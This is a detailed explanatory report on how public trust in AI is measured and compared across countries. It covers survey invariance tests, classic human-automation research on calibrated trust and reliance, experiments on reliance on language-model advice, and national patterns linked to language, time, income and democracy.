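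The fall of 0.009 is just inside the limit of 0.01. The model with equal intercepts had an RMSEA of 0.097, where lower is better. Oksanen and colleagues call values up to 0.06 good, but they relaxed the limit to 0.10 because the measure performs poorly with many groups. The model without any equality constraints scored 0.109, which exceeds even the relaxed limit. Concluding that scalar invariance holds is defensible, but a stricter reader could reasonably decline to do so.

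A scale whose intercepts differ between countries can still be useful for studying how attitudes relate to each other. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they were lethal and how much the machine decided. Its main finding is that people who think AI is beneficial are more likely to support its military uses. This association between attitudes does not depend on the countries' averages being comparable.

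### Partial invariance and alignment

If only some items have different intercepts, researchers can let those intercepts differ between countries and estimate the gap in trust from the other items. This is called partial invariance, and it is what Sun and colleagues settled for. In the example with countries A and B, researchers would let the intercepts differ for the two sharing items and the badly translated one. They would then correctly estimate from the other four items that trust is equal.

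However, the correction applies only to the estimated level of trust, not to the plain average of all seven answers, so a ranking by plain averages would still put B 0.3 points behind. It is also hard to decide which items to free when dozens of countries each have a different awkward item. Yang and Ma tried to fit a partially invariant model to their 68 countries, but the software could not find a solution.

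Alignment was designed for this situation. It estimates separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then chooses the country averages that make the remaining differences as small as possible. Each difference counts as roughly its square root, so four differences of 0.2 add up to about twice as much as one of 0.8. The method therefore tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones.

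For countries A and B, alignment would compare possibilities such as these:

- **Trust is equal.** Three items then differ, by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, at a cost of 0.89 + 0.89 + 0.71, or about 2.5.
- **Trust is 0.3 lower in B**, as the plain averages suggest. All seven items then differ, four of them by 0.3, two by 0.5 and one by 0.2. The cost is about 4.1.

Alignment would correctly estimate equal trust without anyone having to identify the faulty items. But it works only if most items are comparable. If the scandal had lowered five of the seven items by 0.8, alignment would treat those five as comparable and wrongly estimate that people in B trust AI less.

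When Yang and Ma applied alignment to trust in scientists, it gave acceptable results for only two of the scale's four parts, benevolence and openness, so their aligned ranking used only half the questions. Compared with the original ranking, 62 of the 68 countries changed places, by a median of three, and one moved 15. When Yang and Ma compared the aligned ranking with an unaligned one based on the same six questions, 36 countries moved, by a median of one place and at most 11. The broad order hardly changed in either comparison, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.995. For most countries, the choice of questions mattered more than the correction for unequal intercepts.

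### Are the tests too strict?

In a very large sample, the chi-square test can reject equality over differences too small to matter, because it detects any difference beyond chance. When Oksanen and colleagues forced the loadings to be equal in 12 countries, the CFI fell by only 0.001, but the chi-square test still rejected equality at the 0.001 level. Researchers therefore rely on measures such as the CFI, which are less sensitive to sample size. The limits for these measures are conventions, though, and a minister cannot tell from a fall of 0.02 in the CFI how far off her country's score or rank is.

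In a wider dispute that Yang and Ma describe, Welzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers overstate the problem and that imperfect equivalence can still allow valid comparisons. Meuleman and colleagues replied that unequal measurement can distort averages and rankings in ways that are hard to distinguish from real differences. Yang and Ma's results partly support both sides. The uncorrected scores were rarely wrong about whether a country was near the top or the bottom, but if a government celebrated a rise of three places, that rise might not have been real.

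The tests are too lenient in one respect, because they detect only intercepts that are out of line with the others and so miss a bias that affects every item equally. If all of a country's answers rise by half a point because its people tend to agree with statements, the data look the same as if the attitude itself were half a point stronger. All five of Oksanen and colleagues' items begin with "I'm confident in my ability to". If that phrase is milder in Brazilian Portuguese than in Japanese, it could have contributed to the gap between Brazil, which had the highest average (28.7 out of 35), and Japan, which had the lowest (19.3), and the scale would still have passed. The phrase "How willing are you to" in the Melbourne trust items could cause the same problem.

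A measure with only one question cannot be tested this way, because there are no other items to compare it with. Cvetkovic et al. used a single question to measure trust in AI in the same 12 countries in autumn 2024, among people who used smart devices or AI tools daily. Brazil and South Africa came first and second, and they also have the highest scores of the 12 in the Melbourne data. Most of the others ranked differently in the two datasets. Japan came third with 3.8 out of 7, well ahead of Germany (3.1), although the two are level in the Melbourne ranking. Finland, last in that ranking, came seventh.

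The country ranking in this survey also matches which company recruited the respondents. Dynata recruited them in the top six countries (Brazil, South Africa, Japan, Portugal, Australia and the United States), and Norstat, another panel company, recruited them in the bottom six, which are all European. Even if Brazil and South Africa belong at the top, the other four Dynata countries would take the next four places by chance only once in 210 times. The companies may have reached different kinds of people, and a test of invariance would not necessarily have detected this, because it checks how respondents answer the questions rather than who was recruited.

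## What do human-automation researchers mean by calibrated trust?

A trust scale could pass all of these tests and still not show whether people trust AI too much or too little. Psychologists and engineers who study automation have worked on this question since the 1980s, mostly by studying operators who can do a job themselves or hand it to an automatic controller.

Human-automation researchers' central idea is that trust in a system should match its capabilities and actual performance. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, call trust calibrated when the match is exact, and credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. On this view, no level of trust is best for every system. Someone who expects a poor autopilot to fail often is as well calibrated as someone who expects a good one to work, although the first would score much lower in a survey of trust.

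### An experiment with a milk plant

Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that Muir started by combining two theories of trust between people. In the first, people who trust someone expect competence and responsibility, among other things. In the second, trust rests initially on a partner's predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. In work published in 1996, she and Neville Moray tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant and found the reverse order, with faith first. What the operators meant by trust was closer to competence than to responsibility.

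When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor of trust almost throughout. The replication is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that the stages are not fixed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) offers the sensible explanation that trust depends on whatever information people have. A new operator may have read what a machine is for without having seen it work, and so has little to rely on except faith.

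John Lee and Moray used a similar plant for a classic experiment on faults, published in 1992. In such a plant, pumps move milk to a heater. In Jieun Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius is good, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk goes back to be heated again. The operator tries to make as much good milk as possible.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Lee and Moray introduced faults on trials 26 and 40 that made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

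The falls and recoveries took time. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. In simplified form,

trust(*t*) = constant + *a* × trust(*t* − 1) + *b* × output(*t*) − *c* × fault(*t*).

If *a* were 0.6, a fault that immediately lowered trust by three points would still lower it by 1.8 points on the next trial and about 1.1 on the one after. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the model for fighter pilots. They report that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials to the equation without improving the fit. Older experience still affects current trust, because it is already reflected in trust on the previous trial.

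*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. In the second, a model combining trust, operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it and doubted themselves, and manual control in the opposite case. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and showed that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. This gives some support to the opinion surveys, which measure such attitudes, but a general attitude explains only an operator's initial inclination to use automation, not her response to a fault such as a broken pump.

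Lee and See also report that a fault in one controller did not reduce the operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, which operators could learn to correct for.

### Misuse and disuse

Researchers still use Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms for the two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering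 the effect on the people who remain.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can be frequent even when a detector is good. Suppose a fire detector catches 99% of fires and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks without a fire. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a fire, the detector will give about ten false alarms for every real one. About 91% of its alarms will be false, so staff who doubt them have well-calibrated trust. Whether staff should ignore an alarm also depends on the consequences, and ignoring a real fire is far worse than checking a false alarm.

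Misuse is harder to see, since it has no effect until the automation fails. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with 40 people in a flight simulation, over four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability, defined as the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

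After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so constant reliability may relax people's attention more than a good record does. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either routine. According to Lee and See, later experiments found the same pattern in experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. After people took over the monitoring for ten minutes, they were substantially better at detecting later failures.

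People can miss failures without having trusted the routine too much. Moray argued that an operator with several jobs may be right to check a good system only occasionally, because checking takes time from the other jobs. If a check takes one minute and a missed failure wastes an hour, checking every time saves time on average only when the chance of failure is above one in 60. The same reasoning applies to the employees in the Melbourne study who said they had used AI output without evaluating it, which is sensible for a birthday message but probably not for a contract.

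People who generally trust automation are not necessarily more likely to misuse it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures in a system of constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's performance. This was one experiment with an unexpected result, but it is a reason not to assume that a country with a high trust score is gullible.

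### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See reviewed this research and described three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how well differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time, rather than to the system as a whole.

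Suppose a dictation program gets 98% of words right in a quiet office and 70% on a noisy street. Three users expect the following accuracy:

| | Quiet office | Noisy street | Match with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 97% | 71% | Good calibration and resolution |
| Carl | 99% | 95% | Over-trust, mainly in the street |
| Dina | 85% | 83% | Right on average, but poor resolution |

If half of Dina's notes come from each place, her average expectation equals the program's average, 84%. But she will still waste time checking her office notes and miss errors in her street notes. A questionnaire that measured only how much she trusted the program would make her look better calibrated than she is.

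Specificity can concern functions or time. Suppose the program also labels speakers and often confuses two of them. A user with high functional specificity relies on the words but checks the names. If an update makes the program drop the word "not", a user with high temporal specificity trusts the transcripts less until the developer fixes the error. Knowing a system's weaknesses can help users calibrate their trust. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots who knew that a display predicting other aircraft's paths was imperfect divided their attention well between the prediction and the raw data.

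Lee and See define trust slightly differently from the Melbourne team, as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat willingness to rely on the system as a later step, because it also depends on things such as workload and self-confidence. The Melbourne team asks about this willingness.

Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, although the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. Someone can therefore use a system too little because she overrates herself, even if she doesn't underrate the system.

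### Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers now usually give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they adopt correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Both measures are necessary. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people alone are right 60% of the time, independently of the AI. When people don't follow the advice, they use their own judgement. Group A follows 85% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Group B is more trusting and follows 95% of the correct advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

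| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 80 cases | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 cases | 6 | 18 |
| Advice followed in total | 74 | 94 |
| Cases decided alone | 26 | 6 |
| Of these, correct (60%) | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Correct in total | 83.6% | 79.6% |

Group B follows the AI 20 more times and scores four points lower. It would have scored slightly higher, at 80%, by following every recommendation. A ranking by trust, or by how often people follow AI, would put B first.

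It helps to look at what people would have answered alone. They would have been right in 60 cases. The AI can correct them in 32 cases, where it is right and they are wrong (80 × 0.4), and mislead them in 12, where it is wrong and they are right (20 × 0.6). If *h* is the share of right advice that people follow and *f* the share of wrong advice, then

correct answers per 100 = 60 + 32*h* − 12*f*.

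Group A gains 27.2 correct answers from the AI and loses 3.6. Group B gains 30.4 and loses 10.8.

The formula also shows when more trust would help. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, *h* and *f* are equal, and raising both by ten points adds two correct answers. People who followed half of all advice at random would be right 70% of the time, and those who followed 90% would be right 78% of the time. So when an AI performs better than its users, they have a reason to rely on it more. Compared with A, however, B accepts ten points more right advice and 60 points more wrong advice, so the extra reliance does more harm than good.

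Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that use only the informative cases. People first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. "Relative AI reliance" is how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. In the example these are 85% and 70% for group A, and 95% and 10% for group B. The first answer is important because people who agree with an AI may have reached the same conclusion on their own. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to accept the AI's than people who see the AI's answer first.

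Decision theory adds a comparison with the best result a person could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall into two parts, the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the 100 cases contain enough clues to identify every piece of wrong advice. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI 80 times and be right 92% of the time. Group B follows it 94 times, so it must accept at least 14 wrong answers and can be right at most 83.6% of the time. It therefore loses 8.4 percentage points by following too often and another four by following in the wrong cases. Group A follows the AI 74 times, which makes its best possible result 89.6%. It loses 2.4 points by following too rarely and six by choosing the wrong cases.

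The split depends on what clues people have. If nothing distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, people do best by following it every time, and nobody should blame group B for accepting wrong advice. To test reliance fairly, researchers have to establish what a careful person could have noticed, which is often the hardest part of designing the test.

### Experiments with language models

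Chatbot users rarely know how likely an answer is to be correct. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge this. Participants read models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigned to its answer.

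One common way to measure such judgements is to group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. If someone is 90% confident of 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident of another 50, of which 50% are right, the average error is (20 + 10) / 2, or 15 percentage points. This measure corresponds to calibration in Lee and See's sense. A second measure is how often a person is more confident of a right answer than of a wrong one, which is closer to resolution.

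By default, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People seem to have taken length as a sign of knowledge, as they might with a colleague's detailed reply.

Both gaps narrowed when explanations were worded to sound less certain where the model's internal confidence was lower. This remedy changes the system rather than the user, and it reduces users' confidence only where the model is likely to be wrong. A warning that all AI can make mistakes would also lower trust in good answers. But the remedy depends on the model's internal confidence being accurate, so a model that is confidently wrong would still mislead people. Another limitation is that the experiments measured what people believed about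 the answers, and a user can believe that an answer is probably wrong and still submit it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied reliance more directly in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right answers (*h* in the formula above) and wrong answers (*f*). People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

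An assistant can also respond to the user's trust at the moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. When a participant's trust was low, the assistant gave reasons for its advice, and when trust was high, it gave reasons against it. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%, though these are the best results. The gains came from raising trust for some decisions and lowering it for others, which a campaign to raise a national average could not do.

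Access to evidence may also help, if people look at it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could open the evidence behind the AI's verdict, and they used it to check the AI's claims. Plain-language explanations are meant to support this checking but can partly replace it. When participants also had one, they opened the evidence less often, though they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

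All of these experiments used short tasks, and most participants had little to lose from a mistake. People might check more carefully when their own money or health depends on the answer. They might also check less at the end of a working day, as the flight simulation suggests.

### Why good calibration is hard to reach

An AI's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy on particular kinds of task. The AI in the worked example is right 80% of the time, but this could mean 95% in 75 routine cases and 35% in 25 unusual ones. If people who are right 60% of the time on both kinds follow the AI in the routine cases and decide the unusual ones alone, they will be right in about 86% of cases, even if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. But they need to know which cases are unusual for the AI, and these may not be the ones that people find hard.

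The timing and type of errors matter as well. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, notes that researchers studying system reliability had focused on error rates and almost ignored how errors are distributed over time. An aid that fails ten times in one afternoon and then works for a month has the same error rate as one that fails every few days, but users can learn to avoid the first aid just during the period when it is failing. False alarms and missed warnings also call for different precautions, even when they are equally frequent.

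Even with full feedback, people judge a system by more than whether it was right. Yang and colleagues asked 75 adults to remember pictures and pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust in it after every pair.

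Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A well-calibrated person would react the same way, although researchers often describe this as a bias. Suppose she expects an aid to be right 90% of the time. A success is ten points above her estimate, and a failure is 90 points below it. If she moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each result, a failure will move it nine times as far as a success.

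Two other results are harder to defend as good calibration. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. Yang and colleagues illustrate the first result with two imaginary patients for whom a clinical system wrongly rules out the need for a colonoscopy. One has the test anyway and doctors find the growths in time, while the other develops cancer. The second patient will probably lose more trust in the system, although it made the same mistake in both cases.

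Outside the laboratory, people often never learn that the system was wrong. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user notices only a quarter of its errors, she will see five errors in 100 answers and conclude that it is right 95% of the time. Her trust is 15 points too high even though she counted carefully. The errors she misses are probably the plausible ones, such as a wrong date in a well-written summary, so more use would not necessarily correct her estimate.

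People who have stopped using a system face the opposite problem. Lee and See point out that an operator who has switched a pump to manual cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it. They suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment after the automation improved. People who first use a system when it performs badly also trust it less later, even after it has improved.

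This is especially difficult with language models because developers replace them so often. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 after it invented a reference may now under-trust its successors. Someone else may have learned which tasks a model handled well before the next release got better at some and failed at others in new ways. The milk plant's operators worked with the same pumps for 60 trials and gave a rating after each. But a member of the public who answers a survey about "AI" may have used several models under one brand name in the past year without knowing when one replaced another. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) reviews newer research on trust with increasingly capable automation in mind.

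## Do people trust AI more where it is more reliable?

If countries' trust in AI were calibrated, people would trust it more where and when it worked better. But differences in reliability can explain only part of the gap in trust between countries, because much of the world uses the same few chatbots. China is the main exception, since most people there use Chinese models. Gillespie and colleagues found that among employees who use AI at work, 71% in emerging economies and 70% in advanced ones use publicly available tools, while 43% and 41% use tools that their employer manages.

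### Accuracy by language

The same chatbot tends to make more mistakes in Hausa or Yoruba than in English, because language models learn from text and far more of it is in English. Finnish, Hindi and Japanese fall somewhere in between. In the Melbourne ranking, the six countries where most people speak English as their first language average 3.7 out of 7 for trust, lower than the 4.1 average for the other 41. If trust followed accuracy, the English-speaking countries should be near the top.

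| Main language | Average trust |
|---|---|
| English | Australia, Canada and New Zealand 3.6, Ireland 3.7, United States 3.8, United Kingdom 3.9 |
| Spanish | Chile and Colombia 4.0, Argentina 4.1, Mexico 4.2, Spain 4.3, Costa Rica 4.4 |
| Portuguese | Portugal 3.7, Brazil 4.4 |
| German | Germany 3.5, Austria 3.9 |
| Latvian | Latvia 4.3 |
| Estonian | Estonia 4.0 |
| Finnish | Finland 3.2 |

Fewer than two million people speak Latvian as their first language, so models have relatively little Latvian to train on. But Latvians report more trust than people in any of the six English-speaking countries. Brazil and Portugal share a language, and their trust scores differ by 0.7 points.

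Nigeria is the clearest case, with trust in AI 1.7 points higher than in Australia. Chatbots' answers in English are about as accurate for Nigerians as for Australians, so accuracy cannot explain the gap. Their answers in Hausa or Yoruba are probably worse, which makes the gap even harder to justify.

Accuracy may still have some effect on trust. A Yoruba speaker might trust a chatbot less than an otherwise similar English speaker does because it is less accurate in Yoruba, and larger differences between countries could hide this in the averages. The Melbourne score also covers AI in healthcare and hiring, where countries use different systems. But the ranking does not follow chatbot accuracy in each country's language, and the countries at the top and bottom are nearly the reverse of what that accuracy would predict.

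### Falling trust and improving systems

The comparison over time gives a similar result. Language models improved a great deal between 2022 and 2024, but in the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both years, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of 7, and worry rose from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5. (The report's main text gives 2.4 for worry in 2022, but the country figures in its appendix average 2.6.)

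There are at least three possible explanations for this. People's trust may not respond to performance. They may have trusted AI too much at first and corrected that after using it and seeing its mistakes, which is the explanation Gillespie and colleagues prefer. Or "AI" may have brought different things to mind in the two surveys, because the first took place just before the release of ChatGPT and the second two years later.

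If experience corrected people's trust, we might expect trust to have fallen most where use grew most. The report's appendix has the data to check this, and the table shows seven of the 17 countries.

| Country | Willingness to rely, 2022 and 2024 | Employees using AI at work, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.0, 3.3 | 49%, 51% |
| Germany | 4.2, 3.6 | 41%, 50% |
| Brazil | 5.0, 4.4 | 77%, 85% |
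| United Kingdom | 4.1, 3.7 | 37%, 60% |
| United States | 4.2, 3.9 | 37%, 66% |
| South Korea | 4.1, 4.1 | 51%, 67% |
| Finland | 3.4, 3.4 | 56%, 57% |

Trust fell most in Japan, where the share of employees using AI hardly changed. It fell less than half as much in the United States, where use grew most. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the change in employees' use of AI and the change in willingness to rely on it is about 0.01. With so few countries, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the country figures neither support nor rule out the idea that experience corrected trust.

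Other answers also count slightly against it. Self-reported knowledge of AI averaged 2.6 out of 5 in both years, and awareness of which common technologies use AI barely changed. People could have learned about a chatbot's mistakes without either measure changing, but there is little sign that they learned much about AI in general.

The survey may also overstate the growth in AI use. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024. Adoption surely grew, but it may not have doubled, because the question changed. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated the extent of use on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted any answer above "not at all" as use. An employee who vaguely thought the accounts department had an AI tool might have answered "don't know" in 2022 and chosen a low number in 2024.

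The researchers could test whether respondents' understanding of "AI" had changed. Their comparison over time covers AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. The descriptions of the healthcare and human resources uses left respondents less room for interpretation than "AI in general" did. If the arrival of chatbots changed what people were judging, trust should have fallen most for AI in general. Readers cannot check this because the published figures pool all three subjects.

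### Six years of American polls

Unlike the Melbourne comparison, the American polls cover more than two points in time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the answers by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

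| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. Experience of chatbots is a poor explanation for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so nearly every user would have had to become concerned to produce a rise of 14 points. Concern also rose slightly more among people aged 50 and over (16 points) than among younger adults (13 or 14), although older Americans use ChatGPT much less. More likely, people reacted to what they heard about AI, or the word had come to mean something new to them.

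By 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, although Pew had changed the question slightly. Overall concern about AI was the same as in 2023, even though the systems had improved and more people had used them.

Although the average was flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults use AI more, so their growing concern could come from experience with it. But it may have nothing to do with AI's mistakes. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Someone looking for a first job might reasonably worry more about AI because it has improved.

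Gallup's survey with Bentley University comes closest to separating people's views of AI's ability from their views of its overall effect. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked whether AI performs particular tasks better or worse than people do. The share saying "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift was towards saying AI does about as well as people. Over almost the same period, the share who think AI does more harm than good hardly changed, from 40% in 2023 to 39% in 2026, though it dipped to 31% in 2025.

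Americans' opinion of AI's performance therefore seems to have improved slowly as AI improved, while their opinion of its effects did not. They still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years, but that view had softened on all of them except hiring recommendations.

Answers to questions about trust itself have moved in different directions. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Laughlin reports that the share who "do not trust AI at all" rose by nine points to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026. It is hard to think of any deterioration in AI systems over those nine months that would justify such a steep fall in trust.

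For the United States, a change in what people had in mind explains the 2023 jump better than either of the other readings. There is some direct evidence that chatbots now dominate people's idea of AI. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about three in ten people named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot when asked which technology first came to mind, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. But Pew first asked this question in 2026, so nobody knows how people would have answered in 2022.

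The decline is also not worldwide. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people in the countries Ipsos surveyed who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while nervousness also rose, to 52%. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries in Gallup's first international results.

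### Income and national averages

Reliability predicts national scores poorly, so researchers have looked for better predictors. Economic development is the simplest candidate. In the Melbourne study, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Other surveys find a similar divide in feelings about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western ones.

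The label "emerging" is misleading, though. The International Monetary Fund applies it to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, even though both are rich. The 17 emerging economies average 4.5 for trust and the 30 advanced ones 3.8. Those two countries, together with Nigeria, India, China and Egypt, account for much of the difference. Without these six, the emerging average is 4.2.

The pattern can also disappear when the questions are more specific. The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about AI taking jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that the Philippines, the poorest country in its account of the results, had the highest concern about all three. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with the cars and the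 surgery, although Japan is next to last in the Melbourne ranking.

Bautista and colleagues also calculate that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest is between people in the same country. Such a small share is compatible with wide gaps in a ranking. If we count each Melbourne respondent as either willing or not willing to trust AI, differences between countries account for about 6% of the variation, even though the share of people who are willing ranges from 25% to 79% across countries. The small share of variation between countries does mean that nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular person trusts AI.

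Individual characteristics do not fully explain the gaps between countries, either. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, who said in 2023 whether they would use AI as a doctor, a teacher for their child, a mental-health adviser or a companion. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for all four roles. After the researchers adjusted for that trust and for traits such as optimism, anxiety and loneliness, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

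### Democracy and trust in other people

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the Melbourne averages for all 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries tend to trust AI less. The index alone accounts for 47% of the variation in national trust, a correlation of −0.69.

The researchers then added two sets of controls. The first covers the average age, sex and education of each sample and the country's GDP per person. The second covers how much people say they know about AI, how well they say they can use it and how many have had training. The table shows how much lower a country's score is, on average, for each extra point of democracy.

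| Controls | Trust | Perceived trustworthiness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Demographics and GDP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| AI literacy and training | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A five-point increase in democracy, roughly the gap between an authoritarian state and a fairly good democracy, is associated with trust that is 0.9 lower without controls and 0.2 lower with all of them. The 0.2 difference is not statistically significant, as the data are compatible with anything from a fall in trust of about 0.11 per point of democracy to a rise of 0.02. The links between democracy and both perceived trustworthiness and acceptance remain significant with all controls.

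It is hard to say which row is right. People who like AI may also rate their own knowledge of it highly, in which case controlling for self-reported literacy removes part of what the researchers want to explain. But without the demographic controls, the estimated effect of politics includes some of the effect of having too many graduates in the samples from poorer countries. The association is fairly robust. It holds without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and with two other measures of democracy. The results are also similar with democracy scores from 2017, so the effect of recent AI on politics cannot be the whole explanation.

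Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions may demand fewer explanations from a machine, or that people who defer to authority may also defer to AI. They do not test either idea. Another possibility is that some respondents in authoritarian states avoid criticising a technology that their government promotes. Kiss and Rosa-García also describe a study of eight European countries that found no difference in trust in AI solutions between full and flawed democracies.

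Countries where people trust each other less also tend to trust AI more. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) matched the Melbourne scores to the World Values Survey for 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.346 between the two kinds of trust. This accounts for 12% of the variation, and with 38 countries the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.60 and −0.03. Using the countries' ranks instead of their scores gave −0.406.

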